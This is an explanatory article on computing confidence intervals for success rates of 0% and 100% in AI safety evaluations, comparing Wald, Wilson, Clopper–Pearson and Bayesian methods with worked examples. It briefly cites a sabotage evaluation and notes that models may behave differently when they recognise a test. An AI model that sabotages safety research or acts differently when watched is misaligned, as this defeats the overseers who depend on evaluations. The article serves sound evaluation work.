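# Confidence intervals for success rates of 0% and 100% in AI safety evaluations

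## Why the usual error bar vanishes at 0% and 100%

A confidence interval for a success rate is a range for the unknown long-run rate, calculated from a limited number of trials. AI developers and government institutes report many success rates when they test models for safety, such as the share of attempts in which a model breaks into a simulated network. The usual error bar is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It has zero width whenever every trial has the same outcome, even if there were only a few trials.

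Results of that kind are common in safety testing. A recent example comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes attacks by OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth run short. A setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended.

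GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs out of 12, so the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true success rate of 90% on the network would also complete all 12 runs about 28% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 80% would do so about 7% of the time.

### The binomial model and coverage

The standard model for counts like these is the binomial model. The evaluator runs n trials and counts the trials that end in some event, which may be a solved task, a refusal or a harmful act. The model has two assumptions:

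- every trial has the same probability p of producing the event
- the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances in another.

The probability p is the true rate, which the evaluator can't observe directly. The observed rate is p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of events. An observed rate of exactly 0% is called a floor, and one of exactly 100% is called a ceiling. Repeated runs of a few prompts often break the independence assumption, but the problems below arise even when it holds.

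The meaning of the true rate depends on how the evaluator chose the trials. Twelve runs against one network give information about how often the model solves that network from that starting position, but very little about other networks. In other evaluations, each trial is a different prompt from a larger pool. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors in text written by language models, used 180 prompts and greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Repeating a prompt would therefore change little or nothing. The rate is still uncertain, because another random draw of 180 prompts would give a slightly different rate.

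An interval method is a rule that turns k and n into a range. If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, with fresh trials each time, the method's coverage would be the share of the resulting intervals that contained the true rate. The nominal level is the coverage stated in the method's name, such as 95% for a "95% interval". Actual coverage can be lower or higher, and it usually varies with both p and n.

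A two-sided interval has a lower and an upper limit, and at the 95% level it normally allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A one-sided upper bound sets only an upper limit on the true rate and allows the full 5% chance of error on that side. For example, "The model does this in at most 2% of cases" is a one-sided statement.

Everything about a rate of 0% also holds for a rate of 100% if we swap events and non-events. For example, 12 solved runs out of 12 are the same as zero failed runs out of 12. If an interval for the failure rate runs from L to U, the interval for the success rate runs from 1 − U to 1 − L. Most of the worked examples here therefore use a rate of 0%.

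### How the Wald interval loses its width

The textbook interval is the Wald interval, which takes its name from the statistician Abraham Wald:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The central limit theorem justifies the usual error bar. Each trial scores 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the true rate is p, a single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The observed rate, p̂, is the average of n independent scores, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) sets out the theorem for evaluation scores. As n grows, the distribution of √n × (p̂ − p) approaches a normal distribution. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so in a large enough evaluation p̂ should fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true rate about 95% of the time.

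The evaluator cannot calculate that distance because it depends on p, which is unknown. The Wald interval therefore substitutes p̂ for p under the square root. Slutsky's theorem justifies this in the limit of large samples, because the observed rate converges on the true one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the substitution is accurate in a finite sample, and when the observed rate is 0%, the substitution replaces a small positive variance with zero.

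If 0 events occur in 20 trials, the observed rate is 0, the estimated variance is 0 × 1 / 20 = 0, and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0. If the event occurs in all 20 trials, the estimated variance is 1 × 0 / 20, which is also 0. *LatentMD* gives the example of an observed rate of 100% on 180 prompts, where the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%.

The interval has zero width regardless of the number of trials, so 0 events in 20 trials and 0 events in 20,000 produce the same interval. Raising the confidence level does not help, because a 99% Wald interval only changes the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.58, and any multiple of zero is zero. The one-sided interval fails for the same reason. A single event in 20 trials gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, so one event raises the upper limit from zero to almost 15% and makes the lower limit an impossible negative rate.

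The usual error bar vanishes at 0% and 100% because it is calculated from the spread of outcomes within the sample, which is zero when every outcome is the same. The true rate is still uncertain, and that uncertainty depends on the samples the evaluator could have drawn as well as the one they drew. If the true rate is 5% and n is 20, the standard error of the observed rate is 4.9 percentage points, whether the sample has no events or three. The standard error would be zero only if the true rate were exactly 0% or 100%, and a run of identical outcomes cannot establish that.

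AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found no unprompted sabotage by any of four Claude models, using a suite of 297 scenarios. If a model sabotaged the work in 0.5% of such scenarios, an evaluator who ran each scenario once, independently, would still see no sabotage about 23% of the time. AISI cautioned that its result was not enough to conclude that models will never undermine safety work, because the models may behave differently when they recognise a test and the suite covers a limited number of scenarios. Confidence intervals don't measure either problem, so both add to the sampling uncertainty.

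### A limit on coverage

The binomial model shows how much coverage the zero-width interval costs. One trial passes without the event with probability 1 − p. By independence, n trials all pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. Whenever that happens, the Wald interval is the single point 0, and it misses any true rate above 0. So the method misses at least that often, and its coverage cannot exceed

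1 − (1 − p)^n

For a true rate of 5% and 20 trials, the probability of a sample without events is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The coverage of the "95%" interval is therefore at most 64%. Going through every possible count gives the exact figure:

| Events in 20 trials | Wald interval | Probability if the true rate is 5% | Contains 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 35.8% | No |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 37.7% | Yes |
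| 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 18.9% | Yes |
| 3 | −0.6% to 30.6% | 6.0% | Yes |
| 4 | 2.5% to 37.5% | 1.3% | Yes |
| 5 or more | begins at 6.0% or higher | 0.3% | No |

The rows that contain 5% add up to 63.9%. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the first row. Swapping successes and failures gives the same 63.9% for a model that succeeds 95% of the time and gets 20 attempts.

For rare events, the limit on the interval's coverage depends almost entirely on the expected number of events, n × p. When one event is expected, the limit is about 63%, whether the evaluator runs 100 trials at a true rate of 1% or 1,000 trials at 0.1%. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 uses and the evaluator runs 1,000 trials, the limit is below 10%. Raising the limit to 95% takes 59 trials at a true rate of 5%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. Actual coverage can still be below 95% with this many trials, because intervals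 calculated from nonzero counts can also miss the true rate.

This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which guarantees only that coverage approaches 95% for any fixed true rate as the number of trials grows. No number of trials is enough for every true rate, because for any fixed number, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate approaches 0% or 100%.

### Coverage in larger samples

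The Wald interval's coverage can fall sharply when a single trial is added. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated this coverage directly from binomial probabilities. At a true rate of 0.005, it climbs slowly with the number of trials to 0.945 at n = 591, then drops to 0.792 at n = 592.

The drop comes from samples with exactly one event. Their upper Wald limit is approximately 2.958/n, which is 0.005006 at n = 591, just above the true rate, and 0.004997 at n = 592, just below it. From n = 592 on, the intervals for these samples miss the true rate, as the intervals for samples with no events already did. The probability of exactly one event in 592 trials is 15.3%, which is the size of the drop. Samples with no events cannot explain it, because they make up only about 5% of all samples at both sample sizes.

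Coverage then recovers, reaching 0.948 at n = 953, until the interval for two events also falls short of the true rate. The coverage figures in the table come from Brown and colleagues, and the event count responsible for each drop follows from the Wald formula.

| Trials | Expected events at a true rate of 0.005 | Event count whose interval newly falls short | Wald coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 592 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.792 |
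| 954 | 4.8 | 2 | 0.852 |
| 1,279 | 6.4 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 1,583 | 7.9 | 4 | 0.889 |
| 1,876 | 9.4 | 5 | 0.898 |

Brown and colleagues trace the errors to two features of the binomial distribution. Event counts are whole numbers, so coverage changes in jumps, and the distribution is skewed when the true rate is near 0 or 1. The jumps cause most of the error in two-sided intervals, but skew can matter more in one-sided intervals, which safety claims often use.

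Coverage also jumps at true rates away from 0% and 100%. With 100 trials, it is 0.952 at a true rate of 0.106 and 0.911 at 0.107, because the interval for six events ends at about 0.1065. At a true rate of 0.5, coverage is 0.951 with 17 trials but 0.919 with 40. The 99% interval falls further short of its nominal coverage, averaging 0.883 with 20 trials and not reaching 0.99 at any true rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also reports simulations in which Wald coverage is consistently below 0.95.

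### Why the textbook conditions do not repair it

Textbooks have long attached warnings to the Wald interval. Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular texts and found that they allow the interval under conditions such as these:

- the expected numbers of events and non-events, np and n(1 − p), are both at least 5 (in some texts 10)
- the product np(1 − p) is at least 5 (or 10)
- the observed numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5 (or 10)
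- the observed rate plus or minus three estimated standard errors does not take in 0 or 1
- n is "quite large", or at least 50 unless p is very small.

The first two conditions involve the true rate, so an evaluator cannot check them. An evaluator who has seen no events in 200 trials does not know whether the expected number was 5 or 0.005. Even when the conditions hold, coverage can still fall below the nominal level. With 1,279 trials and a true rate of 0.005, the expected number of events is 6.4 and coverage is 0.875. With 40 trials and a true rate of 0.5, the expected numbers of events and non-events are both 20, but coverage is only 0.919.

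More trials do not make the rule reliable, because the true rate can be smaller in a larger evaluation, leaving the expected number of events unchanged. Brown and colleagues prove a version of this. As n grows without limit, the lowest coverage among the true rates that satisfy the first condition is at most 0.875 for a threshold of 5, 0.913 for a threshold of 7, and 0.926 for a threshold of 10.

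Evaluators can at least check the conditions on observed counts, but Brown and colleagues dismiss these too, arguing that a rule based on the data has no meaning in terms of coverage. Coverage is an average over all the samples that a true rate can produce, including those the rule would set aside. This criticism seems a little harsh if the rule is used as a warning. A sample with no events fails any threshold of 5, so an evaluator who follows the rule will not report an interval from 0 to 0. But the rule provides no alternative interval, and reporting "0%" without one is hardly better.

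The drop in coverage at 592 trials shows that requiring at least 50 trials gives no protection when the event is rare. Evaluators also can't apply the exception for a "very small" true rate unless they know beforehand that the rate is very small.

### Advice for language model evaluations

The Wald interval came into language model evaluation through an effort to get error bars reported at all. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) observed that most question-and-answer evaluations lacked them, and recommended standard errors from the central limit theorem, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When each answer is scored 0 or 1, this is the Wald interval. Miller considered the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the data, unnecessary in simple cases. An ordinary bootstrap would not have helped at 0% or 100% anyway, because redrawing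 from identical outcomes yields only identical outcomes.

The advice was conditional on "a large number of questions". Miller's illustrations use evaluations with between 164 and 9,622 questions and made-up scores between 63% and 91.5%, so the estimated variance is far from zero. For such evaluations the recommendation is reasonable, and it was an improvement on publishing no error bar. Miller also suggested that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. That number comes from a calculation that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes about 969 questions under the assumptions chosen. The calculation does not apply to rare events. With 1,000 trials and a true rate of 0.1%, the usual interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

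Bowyer and colleagues answered that methods based on the central limit theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but fail on the small, specialised ones that have become more common. A model can easily get every question right or every question wrong on a small benchmark, they note, and they call the resulting zero-width interval "clearly not right". Their paper's title sets the threshold at "a few hundred datapoints", which is probably too low for safety evaluations. The coverage of 0.792 at 592 trials shows that the expected number of events matters more than the number of trials, and evaluators of dangerous behaviour hope to see very few events.

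Some evaluation papers have since dropped the Wald interval because it collapses to a single point at 0% and 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), on passes that agents did not earn, both give this reason and use the Wilson interval instead. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate true rate, so it keeps a positive width at those observed rates.

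## Computing a Wilson interval at 0% or 100%

Like the Wald interval, the Wilson interval needs only the number of events and the number of trials. *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) seems to have been the first paper to describe it. Statisticians also call it the score interval because it uses the score test.

### Testing each candidate rate

The Wilson interval consists of every candidate true rate p between 0 and 1 that the following test does not reject. If the true rate were p, the observed rate would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The test rejects p if the observed rate is more than 1.96 of these standard errors from p.

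Suppose an evaluator sees no events in 20 trials. The observed rate is 0%, and some of the tests come out as follows:

| Candidate true rate | Standard error at that rate (percentage points) | Distance from 0% in standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 0.45 | Kept |
| 5% | 4.9 | 1.03 | Kept |
| 10% | 6.7 | 1.49 | Kept |
| 15% | 8.0 | 1.88 | Kept |
| 20% | 8.9 | 2.24 | Rejected |
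| 30% | 10.2 | 2.93 | Rejected |

The upper limit is between 15% and 20%. The Wald interval comes from the same kind of test but uses the standard error at the observed rate for every candidate. At an observed rate of 0%, that standard error is zero, so the Wald test rejects every candidate above 0%.

### Solving for the limits

The two limits are the candidates that lie exactly z standard errors from the observed rate, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides of that condition removes the square root:

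(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n) p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) p + p̂² = 0

Its two solutions are the limits of the Wilson interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The first term under the square root is the variance that the Wald interval uses, and it is zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. The second term, z²/(4n²), is positive at every observed rate, so the interval always has some width.

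With no events, the formula becomes much shorter. The last term of the quadratic, p̂², is zero, and p is a factor of what remains:

p × [ (1 + z²/n) p − z²/n ] = 0

One solution is p = 0 and the other is p = z²/(n + z²). This gives a short form for each end of the scale:

- 0 events in n trials: from 0 to z²/(n + z²)
- n events in n trials: from n/(n + z²) to 1.

For a 95% interval, z² is about 3.84. With 0 events in 20 trials, the upper limit is 3.84/23.84, so the interval runs from 0% to 16.1%. With 20 events in 20 trials, the lower limit is 20/23.84, so the interval runs from 83.9% to 100%.

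| Trials | 95% Wilson interval, no events | 95% Wilson interval, all events |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% to 24.2% | 75.8% to 100% |
| 20 | 0% to 16.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 50 | 0% to 7.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 100 | 0% to 3.7% | 96.3% to 100% |
| 180 | 0% to 2.1% | 97.9% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 0% to 0.38% | 99.62% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on the simulated company network, and the interval for its success rate is therefore 75.8% to 100%. That range still includes 80%, the rate for a model that fails one attempt in five. When an event never occurs in n trials and n is at least 100, the upper limit is close to 3.84/n, so ten times as many trials make the interval about ten times narrower.

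At an observed rate of 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval widens as the confidence level rises, unlike the Wald interval. For 0 events in 20 trials, the 99% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 24.9%.

### Why the observed rate is not in the middle

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), which at the 95% level is about (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84). This is the rate an evaluator would get by adding almost four artificial trials to the data, half of them events and half non-events. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write the midpoint as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half. With 20 trials, the weights are 84% for the observed rate and 16% for one half. If there were no events, the midpoint is 16% of one half, or about 8.1%.

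The pull towards one half weakens as real trials accumulate, because the number of artificial trials stays the same. Agresti and Coull quote Wilson's own observation about this midpoint. He wrote that people who allow two standard deviations for error would estimate the rate as (S + 2)/(n + 4), where S is the number of successes.

The artificial trials also explain the width. Agresti and Coull show that the squared standard error behind the interval combines the variance at the observed rate with the variance at a rate of one half, in the same proportions as the real and artificial trials. When all outcomes are the same, the first variance is zero, and the interval's width comes entirely from the second.

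The Wilson interval extends equally far on both sides of the observed rate only when that rate is exactly 50%. With 1 event in 20 trials, the observed rate is 5% and the interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%, about 4 points down and almost 19 points up. With 0 events in 20 trials, the interval runs from 0% to 16.1%, so it extends only upwards. Reporting this result as "0% ± 16.1%" would wrongly suggest that negative rates are possible, and "8.1% ± 8.1%" would wrongly suggest that the evaluator observed a rate of 8.1%. The report should give the observed rate as 0% and state the two limits separately.

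Agresti and Coull calculate that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate is between 15% and 85%. For 10 events in 20 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 29.9% to 70.1% and the Wald interval from 28.1% to 71.9%.

### The Agresti–Coull interval

Agresti and Coull wanted a method that was easier to teach. For a 95% interval, they recommend adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues generalise this to any confidence level by adding z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures, and call the result the Agresti–Coull interval. It has the same midpoint as the Wilson interval and is never shorter.

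For 0 events in 20 trials, the adjusted rate is 1.92/23.84, or 8.1%, and the standard error at that rate is 5.6 percentage points. The interval is 8.1% plus or minus 10.9 points, or −2.9% to 19.0%. The simpler version that adds exactly two successes and two failures gives −2.7% to 19.4%.

The lower limit of the Agresti–Coull interval is negative whenever a sample has no events, and the upper limit for 20 successes out of 20 is 102.9%. Such rates are impossible, so the evaluator has to cut the interval off at 0% or 100%. Some software does this automatically. For example, statsmodels, a statistics library for Python, clips both the Agresti–Coull and the Wald intervals. Clipping one limit doesn't change the other. For 0 events in 20 trials, the upper limit is still 19.0%, compared with 16.1% for the Wilson interval.

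The name "Agresti–Coull" sometimes refers to the Wilson method, so it helps to check which formula a source uses. The US standards agency NIST notes that earlier versions of its statistics handbook used the name this way.

### Coverage near 0% and 100%

With 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate if the sample has zero, one or two events. With three events the interval starts at 5.2%, and with more it starts higher, so it misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore 92.5%, compared with 63.9% for the Wald interval.

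This is a great improvement, but the Wilson interval does worse at some true rates. Brown and colleagues find that when the true rate is 0.1765/n, the coverage of the 95% interval approaches 83.8% as n grows. Agresti and Coull trace this figure to the lower Wilson limit, which is about 0.1765/n in a large sample with one event. A true rate just below this limit is inside the interval only if the sample has no events, which has a probability of about e^(−0.1765), or 83.8%.

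The same thing happens at the lower limit for two events, and again at each higher count, although the drops become smaller. With 100 trials, the lower limit is 0.177% for one event and 0.550% for two events:

| True rate | Samples whose interval contains it | Coverage with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | No events | 95.1% |
| 0.17% | No events | 84.4% |
| 0.18% | 0 or 1 event | 98.6% |
| 0.54% | 0 or 1 event | 89.8% |
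| 0.56% | 0, 1 or 2 events | 98.1% |

The interval for a sample with no events runs from 0% to 3.7%, which contains every true rate in this table. All the misses therefore come from samples with at least one event, where the lower limit is above the true rate. At a true rate of 0.17%, for example, the behaviour occurs at least once in 15.6% of evaluations, and all of these have a lower limit above 0.17%.

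An interval for 0 events misses the true rate only if that rate is above the upper limit, and a sample with no events is then unlikely. If the true rate is just above the limit, the chance of seeing no events is 3.0% with 20 trials and 2.3% with 100, both close to the nominal 2.5%. The drop to 83.8% is therefore no reason to distrust the upper limit after a result of 0%. The drop matters more to an evaluator who has seen a behaviour once and wants to claim a minimum rate for it.

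Near 100%, the Wilson interval's upper limit can be too low. If a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests, the interval ends at 99.82%, so it excludes a true refusal rate of 99.83%.

More trials move these drops closer to 0% and 100% but do not remove them. Agresti and Coull report a minimum coverage of 0.835 with 10 trials and 0.838 with 100. The drop is worse in relative terms at a higher confidence level. Coverage of the 99% interval falls to 0.889, so the interval misses the true rate about 11 times as often as it should.

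Agresti and Coull are not very worried, because coverage is below 0.90 for only 1% of possible true rates with 20 trials and 0.2% with 100 trials. Averaged over all true rates, coverage is between 0.951 and 0.955 at each of the five sample sizes they tabulate, which range from 5 to 100 trials.

This is less reassuring for safety evaluations than for most other uses, because the behaviours of interest often have true rates close to zero. Even near zero, though, coverage in large samples is below 0.90 only in two narrow ranges, where the expected number of events is between about 0.11 and 0.18 or between about 0.53 and 0.55. With 1,000 trials, the first range covers behaviours that occur between roughly once in 9,500 trials and once in 5,700.

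### The modified lower limit

Brown and colleagues correct the worst drops in coverage by lowering the lower limit for samples with very few events. They calculate the new limit from the Poisson distribution, which approximates the number of events when there are many trials and events are rare. In this distribution, the probability of each count depends only on the expected number of events, λ.

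For one event, the new lower limit is the rate at which a sample would have no events 95% of the time. Solving e^(−λ) = 0.95 gives λ = 0.051, so the limit is 0.051/n. For two events, the new limit is the rate at which a sample would have at most one event 95% of the time, and the limit for three events follows the same pattern.

| Events | Usual lower Wilson limit, large samples | Modified lower limit |
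|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177/n | 0.051/n |
| 2 | 0.548/n | 0.355/n |
| 3 | 1.020/n | 0.818/n |

The modified limits allow a 5% chance of error on one side, where a two-sided interval would normally allow 2.5%. This is acceptable near zero because the upper limit can't fall below such small rates. Even in a sample without events, it is almost 3.84/n, well above those rates.

Brown and colleagues suggest changing the limits for one or two events when there are fewer than 50 trials, and for one, two or three events when there are 51 to about 100. The upper limits near 100% need the mirror-image change. With these changes, coverage very close to 0% and 100% tends to be somewhat above 95%.

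Agresti and Coull had earlier suggested the same change for one event only, which raises the minimum coverage to 0.895 in large samples. Their own interval avoids the deepest drop in coverage because its lower limit is at or below zero for one event as well as for none, so the interval still includes very small true rates after a single event. They report that its coverage never falls below 0.92 with more than 10 trials.

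None of these changes affects a result of exactly 0% or 100%. For 0 events in 20 trials, the modified Wilson interval is still 0% to 16.1%, because the lower limit was already zero and the upper limit doesn't change. For 1 event in 20 trials, the lower limit falls from 0.9% to about 0.3%. The skewness-corrected interval recommended in the R package ratesci is another modification of the Wilson method, and is meant to miss the true rate equally often on each side.

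### Which of these intervals to use

For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method. They find the two very similar over most of the scale, but the intervals differ more when there are no events. For 0 events in 20 trials, the Jeffreys interval ends at 11.7%, and Brown and colleagues consider its upper limit too small when there are no events.

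For more than 40 trials, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval because all three methods then give much the same result and Agresti–Coull has the simplest formula. Simplicity is a good reason in an introductory course, but a weak one for an evaluator with a computer. The methods also differ more when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. For 0 events in 100 trials, the upper limit is 4.4% with Agresti–Coull and 3.7% with Wilson. For 0 events in 1,000 trials, the limits are 0.46% and 0.38%. The Agresti–Coull limit remains about a fifth higher however many trials there are. This fits *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), in which Agresti–Coull has the greatest expected length of the five methods compared.

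When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval is the better of the two at any sample size. Agresti and Coull also recommend it for nearly all sample sizes and true rates, and offer their own method mainly for teaching.

### Computing it in software

In Python, SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* calculates the interval from the two counts:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

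result = binomtest(k=0, n=20)
result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
# low = 0.0, high = about 0.1611
```

The evaluator has to specify the Wilson method. SciPy defaults to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which has an upper limit of 16.8% for the same data. The `proportion_confint` function in statsmodels has a riskier default, the Wald interval. For R, Quantargo's *BinomCI* page lists the ordinary and modified Wilson intervals among the function's options.

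SciPy also offers a continuity-corrected Wilson interval, called `wilsoncc`. The correction accounts for using a continuous normal distribution to approximate whole-number event counts. It moves the observed count half a trial towards the count expected under each candidate rate before testing that rate. Fewer candidates fail the test, so the interval is wider.

The continuity correction raises the upper limit from 16.1% to 20.0% for 0 events in 20 trials and from 3.7% to 4.6% for 0 in 100, making the interval about a quarter wider in both cases. Agresti and Coull advise against the correction because it is often as conservative as the Clopper–Pearson interval. When there are no events, the corrected interval is even wider than Clopper–Pearson, so it is a poor choice for an evaluator who wants extra caution.

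## Upper bounds on a behaviour that was never observed

An evaluator who has run a test many times without seeing a harmful act usually wants to claim that the act's rate is below some figure, such as 1%. This claim needs a one-sided upper bound because it sets no minimum rate. When no harmful acts are observed, the evaluator can calculate this bound exactly from the binomial model, without the normal approximation used in the Wilson interval.

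### The exact bound and the rule of three

The exact bound comes from (1 − p)^n, the probability of seeing no events in n independent trials. With 20 trials, this probability is 12.2% at a true rate of 10% and 3.9% at a true rate of 15%. The 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which it equals 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an evaluator observes 0 events in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound allows them to claim that the true rate is at most 13.9%. If the true rate is higher, fewer than 5% of such evaluations end without an event and lead to this false claim. To claim instead that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 13.9%, the evaluator would need a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test.

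When no events are observed, no method that guarantees 95% coverage can give a smaller upper bound than the exact one-sided 95% bound. For example, if a method gave an upper bound of 10% for 0 events in 20 trials and the true rate were just above 10%, about 12% of evaluations would have no events and so get a bound below the true rate, but 95% coverage allows this in at most 5%.

The rule of three is an approximation to the exact bound. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so

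U ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to a medical audience in 1983. Its bound is always slightly too high, but the error soon becomes unimportant as the number of trials grows. For 10 trials the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 25.9%, while for 100 trials they are 3% and 2.95%. The 3 in the rule becomes 2.3 for a 90% bound and 4.6 for a 99% bound.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on the rate when the event occurs in every trial. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or 77.9%.

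### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval applies the same reasoning to any number of events and to both ends of the range. For k events in n trials, the 95% interval has these limits:

- the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer events would have a probability of 2.5%
- the lower limit is the rate at which k or more events would have a probability of 2.5%.

Many authors call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities directly. When a behaviour occurs in none of n trials, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 20 trials, the upper limit is 16.8%. The upper limit approaches 3.69/n as n grows, as a plot in R-bloggers' *Example 10.8* shows.

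The upper limit of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is a 97.5% upper bound, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of falling below the true rate. It is therefore higher than the one-sided bound of 13.9%. Other two-sided intervals may not divide the error equally. Laud warns in *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates* that nominal 95% intervals for comparing two rates can't be assumed to leave 2.5% at each end.

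The evaluator should choose between a one-sided upper bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. Planning a two-sided interval but switching to the smaller one-sided bound if no events occur reduces coverage, even though the two-sided interval's lower limit would be zero anyway. In a large sample with a true rate just above 3/n, the one-sided bound misses the rate in the 5% of evaluations without events, and the two-sided interval misses it in another 1.2%, where the count is unusually high. Coverage is then about 93.8%, not 95%.

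### Bayesian intervals after zero events

To calculate a 95% Bayesian interval, an evaluator updates a prior distribution with the data and takes a range that contains 95% of the resulting probability. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its parameters act roughly like counts of events and non-events that the evaluator adds to the data. After k events in n trials, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) distribution.

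Two common priors are meant to express little or no prior information. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. An equal-tailed 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end.

Under the uniform prior, 0 events in 20 trials give an equal-tailed 95% interval from 0.12% to 16.1%. The data contain no evidence against 0%, but the interval excludes it because the method always cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the posterior probability. The short Python example that Bowyer and colleagues give for language model evaluations returns this interval.

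The lower limit can exclude the true rate of a rare behaviour. With 20 trials and a uniform prior, the lower limit is at least 0.12% for every possible result, so the interval never contains a true rate of 0.1%. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem in their Jeffreys interval by setting the lower limit to zero when there are no events and the upper limit to 100% when every trial is an event. The same change works for the uniform prior.

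An evaluator who wants only an upper bound can instead leave the whole 5% above it. Under the uniform prior, the bound after no events is

1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

This is the exact bound for one additional trial without an event. For 0 events in 20 trials, it is 13.3%, compared with 13.9%.

The Jeffreys prior gives much lower limits, such as 11.7% for 0 events in 20 trials. If the true rate were just above that limit, 8.4% of evaluations would have no events, and their intervals would exclude the true rate. An equal-tailed interval should miss on that side only 2.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues correct this by replacing the upper limit at zero events with the Clopper–Pearson limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), so for a result of exactly 0% the corrected Jeffreys limit is no lower than Clopper–Pearson's.

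More trials do not remove the disagreement between the priors. With no events in a large sample of n trials, the one-sided 95% bound is about 3.0/n under the uniform prior and 1.9/n under the Jeffreys prior. Both bounds shrink as n grows, but the uniform prior's bound remains more than 50% larger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback also observe that different noninformative priors can give conflicting advice when there are no events (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*). They recommend informative priors, which represent what is already known about the rate.

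An informative prior can have a large effect on the upper bound. Suppose an evaluator uses Beta(1, 200), which has an average rate of about 0.5%, and then sees no events in 100 trials. The upper bound is 0.99%, compared with 2.9% under the uniform prior. Using the informative prior instead of the uniform one has the same effect as adding 199 trials without an event. This may be reasonable if the evaluator has good data on a very similar system, but a reader who doubts the similarity has little reason to accept the bound. A report that uses such a prior should also give the bound from the new trials alone.

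Winkler and colleagues warn that using upper bounds and noninformative priors to be conservative may backfire. This can happen because an upper bound also reflects how much testing took place. A safeguard that fails 0 times in 50 tests has an upper bound of 5.8%, while one that fails 10 times in 1,000 has an upper bound of about 1.7%. Choosing the safeguard with the smaller upper bound would favour the second, although it is the only one known to fail.

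### The limits compared

The table gives 95% upper limits for results with no events. The Wilson, Clopper–Pearson, Jeffreys and uniform-prior columns come from two-sided intervals, and the last column gives the exact one-sided bound.

| Result | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys | Uniform prior | One-sided exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/10 | 27.8% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| 0/20 | 16.1% | 16.8% | 11.7% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
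| 0/50 | 7.13% | 7.11% | 4.88% | 6.98% | 5.82% |
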